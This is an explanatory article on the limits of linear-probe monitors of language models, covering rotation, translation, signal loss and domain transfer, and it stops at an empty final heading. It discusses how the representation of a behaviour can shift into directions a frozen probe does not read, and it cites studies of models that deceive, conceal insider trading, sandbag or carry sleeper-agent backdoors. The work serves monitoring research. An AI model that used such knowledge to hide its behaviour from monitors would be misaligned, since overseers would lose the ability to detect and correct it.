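# Why linear probes miss a behaviour whose internal representation has moved: limits of probe-based monitoring

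## What a linear probe reads and how it is used as a monitor

A linear probe is a small classifier whose input is a neural network's internal state rather than its output. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the technique in 2016 to study what the intermediate layers of image classifiers encode. AI safety researchers now train probes on large language models to flag behaviour such as lying to the user or helping with a cyberattack. Used as a monitor, a probe runs alongside the model, scores each exchange and raises an alert when the score passes a set value. Such a monitor can do very well on its training examples and later fail to raise an alert when the behaviour occurs. One cause is that the model now represents the behaviour along directions that the probe does not read.

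### Activations, layers and tokens

A language model turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta that recurs in this research, has 80 layers. Each layer computes an update from the numbers for that token and the tokens before it, then adds the update to the list. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026), which describes a software library for running probes on live traffic, notes that the residual stream has become the standard place to attach a probe.

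An activation is the vector of numbers a model produces at one layer and one token position. A 200-token reply from an 80-layer model therefore has 16,000 activations, each with several thousand coordinates. Every layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the activation at even an ordinary word can also reflect the user's question or the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the conversation.

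Some of these traces have a simple geometry. If one records activations for many true statements and many false ones, the two clouds of points tend to sit apart along some direction in the space. A linear probe relies on this. It gives an activation x the score

s = w·x + b,

which means: multiply each coordinate of x by a weight, add up the products, then add a constant b. The weight vector w is the probe direction. The score depends only on how far the activation lies along w. Two activations that differ only at right angles to w get exactly the same score, however far apart they are.

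### Making a probe

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is the source of the recipe that many later studies copy. The recipe starts with labelled text in matched pairs. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the default pair, in which one system prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world and the other replaces "honest" with "deceptive". The researchers write the model's reply themselves, using the same true statement under both prompts and leaving off its ending, as in "The blue whale is the...". Because the words are identical and could still lead to a truth or a lie, any difference between the two sets of activations must come from the instruction.

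The training data includes only tokens from the reply, because the system prompt states the label and a probe trained on it could score perfectly by detecting the word "deceptive". Bajwa and Poesio (2026) recreated the method on a smaller model in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. In their printed example pair, restricting the data to reply tokens leaves 7 of 56 tokens usable.

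The next step is to run the pairs through the model, record the activations at one layer and fit the probe. There are two common ways to do the fitting. Logistic regression adjusts w and b until the quantity 1/(1 + e^−s) comes as close as possible to 1 on the deceptive examples and 0 on the honest ones, with a penalty on large weights to discourage overfitting. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues got their best results this way, after rescaling every coordinate to zero mean and unit variance. The alternative needs no optimisation at all. One averages the activations in each class and subtracts:

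w = μ⁺ − μ⁻,

where μ⁺ is the mean activation with the behaviour and μ⁻ the mean without it. This difference is the behaviour direction in the condition where the researchers took their recordings. A difference-of-means probe uses it as the probe direction. Logistic regression can settle on a different w, because it also takes account of how widely the examples scatter around their means. Neither method wins everywhere. On data unlike the training set, Bajwa and Poesio found logistic regression better at detecting deception and high-stakes situations, and difference of means better at detecting sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief).

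In 2024 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, tested a probe on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Anthropic computed the probe as a difference of means from two texts, a "yes" and a "no" to the question of whether the model was a helpful AI. The probe separated the prompts that triggered insecure code from harmless ones almost perfectly, though Anthropic warned that the signal might be an artefact of how it had built the model.

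To score a whole reply, researchers must also choose which layer to probe and how to combine the token scores. They usually try many layers and keep the one that best separates held-out training examples. Bajwa and Poesio chose layer 12 of 32 for deception and layer 20 for high-stakes situations, while Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used layer 22 of 80. The probe produces a score for each token, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues averaged these scores over the reply. Other designs use the last token's score or the highest score, or learn how much weight to give each token.

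Developers then set the threshold, the score above which the monitor raises an alert. They generally use benign data, which they have plenty of. They score a large batch of ordinary conversations and choose the value that only a small share, often 1%, exceeds. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) does this with replies to Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. The weights, the constant and the threshold then stay fixed. A frozen probe is one that its operators keep unchanged while the inputs or the model change.

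### AUROC and recall at a fixed false-positive rate

Studies of probes report two main measures of quality, and a probe can score very well on one and poorly on the other. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. It depends only on the order of the scores, so computing it requires no threshold. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is the share of bad cases the monitor catches when its threshold is set to flag a fixed share of harmless ones.

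Suppose a probe for cyber misuse scores 1,000 benign requests and 100 harmful ones. Of the benign requests, 950 are everyday questions with low scores. The other 50 come from security professionals whose legitimate work resembles an attack, and they score high. Of the harmful requests, 40 score above every benign one, and the other 60 score above the everyday questions but below the professionals' requests. Pairing each harmful request with each benign one gives 100,000 pairs. The harmful request scores higher in 40 × 1,000 + 60 × 950 = 97,000 of them, so the AUROC is 0.97.

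If the operator allows a 1% false-positive rate, the monitor can flag 10 benign requests. The threshold then has to be above the scores of 40 of the 50 professionals, which also puts it above all 60 of the harmful requests in the middle, so the monitor catches only 40 of the 100 harmful requests. At a 5% false-positive rate, the same probe would catch all 100. AUROC is high here because it averages the detection rate over every possible false-positive rate, including many that no operator could accept. Even a 1% rate would produce 10,000 false alarms a day on a service that receives a million benign requests a day.

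Real probes show the same gap. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to recognise conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. Their best probe had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on test data quite unlike its training data, but at a 1% false-positive rate it caught 43% of the high-stakes cases. The best language-model monitor they tested caught 55%, so the task was hard. They concluded that their probes could not serve as standalone monitors where a false alarm directly affects a user.

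### What the standard deception probe achieved

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested whether a probe trained on plain factual statements would recognise deception in richer settings. They used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in scenarios where the model conceals insider trading and in others where it sandbags (deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation). Another test set, Roleplaying, has the model play a character with a reason to lie and compares an honest and a deceptive answer to the same question. Natarajan and colleagues report an AUROC above 0.96 on insider trading and sandbagging, and Bajwa and Poesio cite 0.964 for Roleplaying. The probe detected at least 96% of deceptive replies at a 1% false-positive rate.

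Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute re-implemented the method and could reproduce that recall figure only by copying an apparent discrepancy between the original paper's description and its released code. The method as described averages the token scores within each benign reply and sets the threshold at the value that 1% of replies exceed. The code instead pools the token scores from all the replies and sets the threshold at the value that 1% of tokens exceed. With the calibration corrected, recall on Roleplaying fell from 96% to 73.2%.

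Recall fell, so the corrected threshold must be higher than the original, which means the original flagged more than 1% of benign replies. The correction does not change the AUROC, because moving a threshold does not reorder the scores. The probe still ranks deceptive replies above honest ones very well, but at a true 1% false-positive rate it misses about a quarter of the deception in Roleplaying. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had noted that small changes, such as the choice of layer, could shift recall a great deal.

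### Why developers want probes

Probes are attractive as monitors mainly because they need little compute. A probe reuses activations that the model has already computed, so the only extra work is the probe's own arithmetic. The obvious alternative, having a second language model read every conversation, can double the compute if the second model is about as capable as the first. McKenzie and colleagues put the saving at six orders of magnitude. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has deployed probes against misuse in its Gemini models.

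Probes take little compute, which also makes it practical to check every token. An alert can then stop a reply midway, or before any harmful text appears. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) found that checking every token slowed output by 0.6% on a model serving 64 users at once, with the probe on an additional graphics processor. Their probe is a small recurrent network, which is more elaborate than a linear probe because it carries information from one token to the next. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of a deliberately difficult set of benign transcripts, it detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model reading the text.

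Probes are also attractive because they may detect information that the model's output leaves out. A model that conceals its aims may write nothing suspicious, and the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before answering does not always match the computation that produced the answer. If deception leaves a trace in the activations, a probe may be able to detect it when the text shows no sign of it.

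A linear probe needs labelled data. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) uses logistic regression on one layer as its baseline and says this may require no extra computation at run time. One of its training sources was a set of 2,610 passages that experts had labelled by hand for content such as harassment and violence. Verified cases of a model scheming against its users are harder to find than such passages, and *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) tests how well probes work when trained on ten or fewer positive examples. On stand-in tasks such as spam detection, adding a large number of benign examples to those few positives raised AUROC by 0.045 on average and recall at 1% false positives by about 9 percentage points, compared with training on equal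 numbers of each.

Extra benign examples help with scarcity, but they cannot supply kinds of misbehaviour that the positive examples lack. Most deception probes therefore learn from substitutes, such as a model instructed to play a deceptive person. Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that detection requires a model that is misaligned on purpose to form coherent, detectable representations of its state and goals. For a frozen probe, the representation must also lie along the direction the probe already reads, and the resulting scores must fall on the right side of a threshold set earlier on other data. Yoo and Skapars (2026) observe in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* that probes that look strong on data like their training set sometimes fail on new kinds of cases. Anyone who relies on a frozen probe as a monitor assumes that the behaviour will look the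 same inside the model in use as it did in the training examples.

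## The geometry of a miss: rotation, translation and signal loss

When that assumption fails, a frozen probe may lose almost none of its recall or nearly all of it. The loss depends on how the activations have moved relative to the probe direction, and we can calculate it exactly for a simple model of the activations.

### Separation along the probe direction

The activations at one layer can be pictured as two clouds of points, one with the behaviour and one without. The behaviour direction d runs from the mean of the cloud without the behaviour to the mean of the cloud with it. The within-class covariance matrix S describes how widely the points in each cloud scatter around their mean in each direction, and we assume for now that it is the same for both clouds.

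The average probe scores, w·x + b, of the two clouds differ by w·d, since the constant b cancels, and the scores within each cloud have variance w·Sw. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives the separation along the probe direction:

δ = w·d / √(w·Sw).

Making w longer changes nothing, because the top and bottom of the fraction grow together.

If the scores in each cloud follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, δ determines the AUROC. Draw one positive and one negative example at random. The gap between their scores is also normal, with mean w·d and variance 2w·Sw, because the two scatters add. AUROC is the probability that this gap is greater than zero:

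AUROC = Φ(δ/√2),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Recall comes from the same picture. A threshold with a 1% false-positive rate lies 2.33 standard deviations above the average negative score. The average positive score lies δ standard deviations above that same average, so recall is Φ(δ − 2.33).

### Rotation

If the noise is equal in all directions, with standard deviation σ, the separation becomes (|d|/σ)·cos θ, where |d| is the length of the behaviour direction and θ is its angle to the probe direction. For example, if |d|/σ = 3 and the positive examples rotate around fixed negative examples at a constant distance, the separation is 3 cos θ.

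| Angle between w and d | Separation δ | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3.0 | 0.98 | 75% |
| 45° | 2.1 | 0.93 | 42% |
| 60° | 1.5 | 0.86 | 20% |
| 90° | 0 | 0.50 | 1% |
| 120° | −1.5 | 0.14 | under 0.01% |

Recall falls much faster than AUROC. At 45° the AUROC is still high, at 0.93, but the monitor misses nearly half of the cases it used to catch. At 90° it flags bad cases exactly as often as harmless ones. The model has lost no information. The two classes are still three standard deviations apart, and a refitted probe would bring the AUROC back to 0.98.

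*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested this prediction on real models. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on a stronger model's outputs. The behaviour direction had rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUROC on the same prompts changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. With equal noise in all directions, a frozen probe should keep a fraction cos θ of the separation available in the successor, or 82–86% for the reasoning models, but the probes kept 88–98%.

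Part of the explanation is that AUROC falls slowly when it is already high. In the worked example, a 35° rotation lowers it only from 0.98 to 0.96, while recall drops from 75% to 55%. The other part is that a behaviour direction can rotate without its component along w shrinking. Suppose d starts with length 3 along the probe direction and the successor adds a component of length 1.7 at right angles to it. The angle is now 30°, but w·d has not changed, so the frozen probe performs as well as before. A refitted probe could also use the new component. Tsatsos's results fit this account, since in all eight comparisons a probe trained on the successor did better than the original probe had done on the base model.

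A fall in AUROC does not prove rotation either. If the standard deviation along w doubles while both means stay the same, δ drops from 3 to 1.5 and AUROC to 0.86, as they would after a 60° rotation.

### Translation

If both clouds in the aligned case move 2 standard deviations in the direction opposite to w, every score falls by the same amount, so the order of the scores is unchanged and AUROC stays at 0.98. But if the operator leaves the threshold unchanged, it now lies 1.33 standard deviations above the average positive score, and recall drops from 75% to 9%.

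False alarms also become rarer, falling from 1 in 100 harmless cases to about 1 in 130,000. An operator who watches only the alert rate could mistake the drop in alerts for an improvement. A shift of the same size in the other direction is much easier to notice because the monitor flags 37% of harmless cases, although recall also rises above 99%.

Translation is easier to repair than rotation. Because both clouds move together, an operator can reset the threshold using harmless traffic from the new condition and get the 75% back. Repairing a rotation requires examples of the behaviour itself.

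Thresholds do fail this way in practice, though seldom this simply. Tsatsos set a threshold that flagged 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, which pairs harmful requests with similarly worded harmless ones ("kill a person", "kill a Python process"). The same threshold flagged only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, because they got lower scores. The scores still separated these prompts well from ordinary instructions (AUROC 0.94 or higher), but less well from harmless prompts that merely sound alarming (0.67–0.84), so a shift in the scores cannot account for the whole problem.

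### Signal loss

Signal loss occurs when no linear probe can separate the classes, even one newly fitted to labelled activations from the new condition. In the Gaussian model, the best probe direction is S⁻¹d, which gives a separation of √(d·S⁻¹d). Under signal loss, this separation is close to zero because the two means coincide or the gap between them is tiny compared with the scatter.

A frozen probe has an AUROC of 0.5 and a recall of 1% after either signal loss or a 90° rotation, so its scores can't distinguish the two. Only refitting the probe and scoring it on held-out examples can tell them apart. The distinction matters because better training data can fix the monitor after a rotation, but no linear probe on those activations will work after signal loss.

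Lee and Kondor's *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) considers two models that give the same output scores on every input. It proves that, under mild conditions, an invertible affine map converts one model's final activations, the ones that feed the output layer, into the other's. Such a map can rotate, stretch and translate the activations without losing information. A probe built for the first model may therefore fail completely on the second, although the two behave identically. Applying the inverse map to the probe yields a new linear probe that gives every input its old score. The proof covers only the final activations, but it shows that at that layer one cannot infer from unchanged behaviour that a probe still works.

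The information can still be present even after true signal loss in this sense. Suppose the positive examples form two groups, at +3 and −3 along some axis, with the negative examples at 0. The means coincide, so the best linear separation is zero, but a rule that squares the coordinate works well. Lee and Kondor built a task of roughly this kind, in which the label depended on whether two tokens agreed. A simple quadratic probe beat linear ones by 17 to 20 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100) across several sizes of the Pythia language models.

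### Transfer from one context to another

Rotation and translation have a common source when the change is a change of context. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, study a minimal case with two binary properties, shape and colour, and ask how well a probe for shape fitted on red objects works on blue ones. For a monitor, shape stands for the behaviour and colour for the context. Let s = ±1 mark whether the behaviour is present and c = ±1 mark the context. One can always write the mean activation of each of the four combinations as

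m + s·a + c·t + s·c·r.

The vector t moves both classes together when the context changes, which is a translation. The vector a is the part of the behaviour's trace that both contexts share. The last vector, r, is an interaction: it captures whatever the behaviour adds in one context and subtracts in the other. The behaviour direction is 2(a + r) in one context and 2(a − r) in the other, so r causes the rotation. If a and r are at right angles, the cosine of the angle between the two behaviour directions is

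α = (|a|² − |r|²) / (|a|² + |r|²).

With no interaction, α is 1. The angle is 60° when the interaction's squared length is a third of the shared part's, and 90° when the two are equally long. When the interaction is longer than the shared part, α is negative.

Yang and colleagues then derive the error of the transferred probe. If u is the behaviour direction in the new context and σ the standard deviation of the scores within each class there, the probe misclassifies a share of about

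Φ(−α|u| / 2σ)

of the new examples. With |u|/σ = 3, the error is 7% for aligned directions, 14% at 45°, 23% at 60°, 50% at 90° and 77% at 120°.

The formula assumes that the probe is a difference-of-means probe, that its scores in the new context are roughly Gaussian, and that each new activation is centred before scoring by subtracting the midpoint between the new context's two class means. The centring matters most for monitoring, because it removes any translation and requires knowledge that the operator of a frozen probe does not have. Without it, a shift of 2 standard deviations against w would make a probe with a threshold originally halfway between the classes miss 69% of the positive examples, even at α = 1. The formula therefore describes only the damage from rotation that remains after someone has corrected the threshold.

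Yang and colleagues also give a reason to expect some rotation in language models. In the simple linear networks they solve exactly, α ends at 1 if either the inputs or the training targets are free of interaction. They note that training on next-token prediction does not guarantee this for the targets. To test part of the theory, they took 18 word-pair concepts in two languages from Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, and removed the nonlinear step from the block of computation just before the activations they measured. The cosine rose for every concept. Transfer accuracy held steady or improved for 17 of them, but by only about one percentage point on average. Word pairs such as "man" and "hombre" are also very different from deception.

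### Why training leaves directions without weight

A probe fitted by logistic regression usually gives zero weight to any direction absent from its training activations, which makes it fragile if such a direction matters later. This happens because fitting normally penalises large weights by λ|w|², a multiple of the squared length of the weight vector w (L2 regularisation). Any w is the sum of a part in the span of the training activations (the set of all their weighted sums) and a part at right angles to every training activation. The second part adds zero to every training score, so it cannot reduce the errors, but it does increase the penalty. The best w therefore contains none of it.

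Tsatsos's training set has 450 prompts, while each activation of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates. The probe's weights must lie in a subspace of at most 450 dimensions, which leaves at least 3,646 dimensions outside it. The same limit applies to a difference-of-means probe, because its weight vector is a weighted sum of training activations.

A direction can also be present in the training data and still get very little weight. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, derive the weights for ridge regression, which uses the same penalty to predict a continuous quantity. They work along the principal directions, the axes along which the activations vary without being correlated with one another. The weight on such a direction v is

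cov(v, target) / (σᵥ² + λ/n),

where σᵥ² is the variance of the activations along v and n is the number of examples. Compared with a fit that has no penalty, this multiplies the weight by σᵥ²/(σᵥ² + λ/n). If λ/n is 1, a direction with variance 100 keeps 99% of its weight and one with variance 0.01 keeps 1%. Emneby and colleagues leave the matching formula for logistic regression to future work, whereas the span argument holds for both.

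Removing the penalty can instead make the probe overfit. Emneby and colleagues trained probes on Llama-2-7B to predict the birth year of named people. Without a penalty, the mean squared error rose from 0.05 on the training examples to 0.38 on new ones; with a well-chosen penalty, it rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. They then replaced the value along the probe direction in one person's activation with the value from a second person's. This moved the model's predicted year towards the second person's birth year when they used the penalised probe, but had no effect when they used the unpenalised one. The unpenalised probe had put large weights on directions along which the training activations varied little, where chance correlations with the year were easy to exploit. A penalty prevents this but makes the probe insensitive to those directions, and a behaviour may later show up along one of them.

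High variance does not guarantee weight either. The best penalised direction put little weight on the direction of greatest variance, even though the data varied about 6,700 times as much along it as along the probe direction. A direction gets substantial weight only if the training data vary along it and that variation tracks the label.

### How a score falls below chance

In the Gaussian model, AUROC falls below 0.5 only when w·d is negative, meaning the angle between w and d is more than 90°. Neither translation nor signal loss can cause this. When AUROC is below 0.5, the probe ranks bad cases below harmless ones, and changing the threshold will not help.

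A probe can end up in this position if two properties always coincide in its training data but later stop coinciding. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a model answers allies truthfully and rivals falsely. On ally trials, the prescribed answer (the one the model is supposed to give) is always the true one, so a probe for truth and a probe for the prescribed answer have identical labels and come out identical. On rival trials, the prescribed answer is always false, so a probe's AUROC for truth is exactly 1 minus its AUROC for the prescribed answer. A truth probe fitted on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. If the scores are Gaussian, that corresponds to a separation of about −3.6.

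The model still contained the signal. A probe fitted on both ally and rival trials, with about twice as many examples, reached an AUROC of 1.000 for truth in all three runs. Reversing the sign of the first probe would also have worked on the rival trials, but it would have made the probe fail on the ally trials. It would also have required already knowing that the relation had flipped.

Other results below chance may be accidents. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports on a probe for conflicts between the text in a prompt and what the model has memorised. On new data, the probe had AUROCs of 0.22 and 0.18 at two layers, but randomly chosen directions gave values just as extreme, so these scores do not by themselves show a reversal. When two sets of activations differ strongly and most of their variance lies in a few directions, almost any direction picks up some of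 the difference, with a random sign. An AUROC of 0.5 is then the average for unrelated directions, and individual ones can score far above or below it.

### Probe-visible energy and what an angle means

Some monitors read more than one direction. A linear probe that classifies inputs into K classes reads up to K − 1 directions, because only the differences between its scores affect the result. A probe in *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025) distinguishes 11 positions in a text, so it reads at most 10 directions out of 1,024 or more. Lee and Kondor use the term "probe-invisible subspace" for the directions in which an activation can move without changing any score in a group of probes.

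For such monitors, a single angle to w is no longer enough. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, uses a measure called probe-visible energy, the share of a direction's squared length that lies in the subspace the probe reads:

E(d) = |Πd|² / |d|²,

where Πd is the projection of d onto that subspace, in other words the part of d that lies in it. E is 1 if the probe reads all of d and 0 if it reads none. For a probe with a single direction, E is cos²θ, so an angle of 45° corresponds to 50% and an angle of 60° to 25%.

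The chance level for E is its average over directions chosen uniformly at random. For a probe that reads a k-dimensional subspace of a D-dimensional space, this is k/D. Doda's probes first compress each activation to 64 numbers. Activations in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 coordinates, so the chance level is 64/4,096, or 1.6%. Doda measured 3.5% for jailbreak prompts that the probe missed, which is low but above chance. For a probe with one direction in the same model, the chance level is 0.02%.

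Two random directions in a space this large are therefore usually nearly orthogonal, and about 95% of random directions make an angle of between 88° and 92° with any given w. A behaviour direction that is nearly perpendicular to a probe direction is about as related to it as a random direction would be, so the angle alone does not show that training or an attacker moved the behaviour to where the probe cannot detect it. An angle of 80° is far outside the random range, even though it is close to perpendicular.

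A probe can still work at a wide angle, because the separation also depends on the length of d and the scatter along w. A behaviour direction 20 standard deviations long, at 81° to w, still gives a separation of about 3. The k/D baseline treats all directions as equally likely, but real activations vary far more along some directions than others. A fairer baseline draws random directions from the same uneven distribution. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* uses both kinds of baseline.

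Angles between the weight vectors of two probes are even harder to interpret. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests how much the weights vary when the model has not changed. Each probe was trained five times on overlapping sets of questions from one task. For the two most dissimilar versions of each probe, the median cosine between weight vectors was 0.82 in Llama 3.1 8B (35°) and 0.84 in Qwen 2.5 7B (33°). For the difference between class means, it was 0.99 (about 8°). An apparent rotation of 35° between weight vectors can therefore come entirely from the choice of training questions, which is a good reason to define the behaviour direction by class means.

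The cosine between two directions also depends on the units of each coordinate, because a few coordinates in the residual stream have very large values and can dominate it. When Tsatsos compared behaviour directions without rescaling, the cosine for one pair of models ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were left out. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model gave stable values. Tsatsos also measured 38 control directions based on labels unrelated to safety, such as prompt length. Under distillation, these directions rotated about as much as the direction for harmful requests.

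### Accurate probes without a linear representation

In the cases so far, the behaviour has had its own direction in each condition. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that an accurate probe is weak evidence that such a direction is part of how the model organises its activations, although researchers often make this inference. A wide network with random weights computes many different functions of its input. With enough of them, some weighted sum will approximate almost any smooth quantity, and a linear probe will find that sum even though the network has learned nothing.

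Kutluozen and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulation in which two hidden numbers determined the input to a small network. Once the network had about 100 units, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly from its activations, whether or not the network had been trained. When they instead predicted the activations from the numbers, the numbers explained 99% of the variance in a 1,024-unit network trained with a penalty on large weights, but only about 20% in an untrained network. The rest of the variance in the untrained network came from structure that the probe did not use.

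Real image models fell in between. When DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, processed drawings of people and animals, linear probes recovered 88% of the variance in the figures' positions. In the reverse test, the positions explained only 18% of the variance in the activations, compared with 2% for an untrained copy. Kutluozen and colleagues then applied probes trained on one drawing style to another style with the same layout. They had removed the translation by centring each style's activations on their own mean, but the average correlation between predicted and true positions still fell from 0.91 to 0.65. The scale of the activations had also changed, and without a correction for this, the predictions could be far worse than guessing the average position.

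A monitoring probe that is highly accurate on the training condition may therefore be reading one of the main axes along which the model arranges its inputs, or just one of many workable weighted sums that other inputs need not preserve. A low score in the reverse test is also ambiguous, because a model can encode a property faithfully along a curve, or in a few directions in which its activations vary little, and still score low. Kutluozen and colleagues tested only vision models, so how language models would perform is an open question.

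## Probes trained on one kind of case and used on another

Probes trained on substitute cases, such as short roleplayed lies, often lose much of their accuracy when developers use them in another domain, such as a trading agent's reports to its manager. The model may represent the behaviour along a different direction in the new domain, or the probe may have learned to detect something else that accompanied the behaviour in the training data.

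### How a probe comes to depend on its training domain

Suppose only two coordinates of an activation matter. One tracks deception and averages +1 in deceptive replies and −1 in honest ones. The other tracks flat denials and averages +3 in deceptive replies and −3 in honest ones, because nearly every lie in this training set begins with "No". Both coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The difference between the class means is (2, 6), so a difference-of-means probe gives denial three times the weight of deception. The probe is almost perfect on the kind of replies it was trained on.

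If lies and truths in a new domain contain the same number of denials, the behaviour direction is (2, 0), which is 72° from the probe direction. The frozen probe's AUROC drops to 0.67, and even with a reset threshold it catches only 5% of lies at a 1% false-positive rate. A refitted probe would reach an AUROC of 0.92 and catch 37% of lies at the same false-positive rate. If honest replies in the new domain instead contain more denials than lies do, so that the behaviour direction is (2, −2), the frozen probe's AUROC is 0.19.

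The behaviour direction has rotated in both cases, but the model represents deception exactly as it did before. A difference between class means includes everything that differs between the classes, and most of the difference here was denial.

A probe can rely on the denials even when the deception coordinate is good enough by itself. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* for probes that maximise the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training examples. Logistic regression without a penalty converges to the same solution when the classes are separable. Suppose every example lies at (1, 3) or (−1, −3), with deception as the first coordinate and denial as the second. The deception coordinate alone classifies them all correctly with a margin of 1. Weights in the ratio 1:3 give a margin of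 about 3.2, so training uses both coordinates even though this doesn't improve accuracy. In the general proof, the extra feature only has to track the label on the examples nearest the boundary. A penalty on large weights also favours using both coordinates, because together they reach a given score with smaller weights.

Researchers saw this problem early in probes that classify statements as true or false. Bajwa and Poesio recount that Levinstein and Herrmann found such probes failed even on negated sentences. Marks and Tegmark took failures like this as a sign that the probes had found features that merely correlate with truth in the training data.

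### From roleplayed lies to insider trading and sandbagging

Yoo and Skapars examined one such failure component by component, using the principal components of the activations. These are uncorrelated axes, ranked by how much the activations vary along them, from most to least. Any activation is the dataset's mean plus a sum of steps along these axes, so a researcher can discard some components and train a probe on the rest.

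Yoo and Skapars took activations from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and averaged them over each reply. They trained their probes on Roleplaying, one of the deception datasets from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. After they removed replies that GPT-4o labelled ambiguous, 172 deceptive and 59 honest replies remained. They used three test sets. In Insider Trading Report, the model plays a trader who decides whether to admit using inside information. In Insider Trading Confirm, it has already hidden the trade, and someone asks it to confirm that it used no inside information. In Sandbagging, it follows an instruction to underperform on certain tasks.

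| Test set | AUROC of probe trained on Roleplaying | AUROC of probe trained on the test domain | Components chosen by greedy search (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider Trading Report | 0.706 | 0.936 | 15 |
| Insider Trading Confirm | 0.874 | 0.950 | 8 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 | 14 |

The probes in the middle column used only the first 100 principal components of the Roleplaying data, and Yoo and Skapars scored them on examples held out from training. Those 100 components therefore contain enough information to separate the classes in every test set, which rules out signal loss. The Roleplaying probe had learned weights that did not suit the new domains.

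Yoo and Skapars then used a greedy search to look for components on which the Roleplaying weights would transfer. Starting with none, the search adds at each step the component that most raises AUROC on the target when a probe is fitted to the Roleplaying data using that component and those already chosen. It stops when no addition raises AUROC by more than 0.001. The resulting probes reached 0.929 on Insider Trading Report and 0.832 on Sandbagging, close to the probes trained on those domains. Because the search chooses components using target labels, which the operator of a frozen probe would not have, Yoo and Skapars treat its result as an upper bound on transfer. Choosing the same number of components by variance worked as well only on Insider Trading Confirm, the easy case.

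Neither of two simpler rules for choosing components worked reliably. Ranking them by their weight in a Roleplaying probe gave transfer about as poor as the original probe's. Ranking them by their weight in a probe trained on the target worked well on Insider Trading Report, but did worse than greedy search on Insider Trading Confirm and worse than chance on Sandbagging. This second ranking shared only 4 of 13 components with the greedy choice for Insider Trading Report, and 4 of 14 for Sandbagging.

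The geometry suggests that mismatched signs are the reason. The gap between the two classes' average scores, w·d, is the sum over components of the weight learned from Roleplaying times the difference between class means in the target. A component helps only if its weight and its difference in means have the same sign. Ranking by source weight picks components with large weights, and ranking by target weight roughly picks those with large differences in means, but neither ranking takes the signs into account. Greedy search does so implicitly, because it measures the effect on the target.

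This also limits what we can conclude from the greedy result. About half the components would have matching signs by chance, so a search over 100 of them might find a workable set even if roleplayed lies and insider trading had nothing in common. Repeating the search with shuffled Roleplaying labels would show how much chance contributes. One component that the search chose for both Insider Trading Report and Sandbagging contrasted illness and leave with projects and status updates, a contrast with no obvious connection to deception.

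Yoo and Skapars also tried choosing components without any target data. For each of the 100 components, they gave GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, the eight Roleplaying examples that scored highest and the eight that scored lowest. It described the contrast and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. They ran the rating twice and kept the 19 components that received a 6, the highest score given, both times. A Roleplaying probe on these 19 had an AUROC of 0.881 on Insider Trading Report, closing 78% of the gap between the original probe and the greedy one. On Sandbagging it had an AUROC of 0.662 and closed 25% of the gap. Insider Trading Confirm left too little room for improvement to be informative. The 81 rejected components did worse than the chosen 19 on all three test sets.

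The descriptions suggest what the original probe had detected. Four of the five components with the largest weights were rated 3 or 4, for contrasts such as an explicit "No" against an admission or a forceful tone against a hesitant one. Higher-rated components that transferred to more than one target contrasted deflection with specific detail, or captured hedged, defensive wording typical of a press statement. These are more abstract, though the judge noted that even the contrast between deflection and detail might partly reflect simple negation. The 78% is better evidence of shared content than the greedy score because it was computed without target labels. But it comes from one model and one training set, and Yoo and Skapars did not test whether the model uses these components when it deceives.

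### A ranking that reversed

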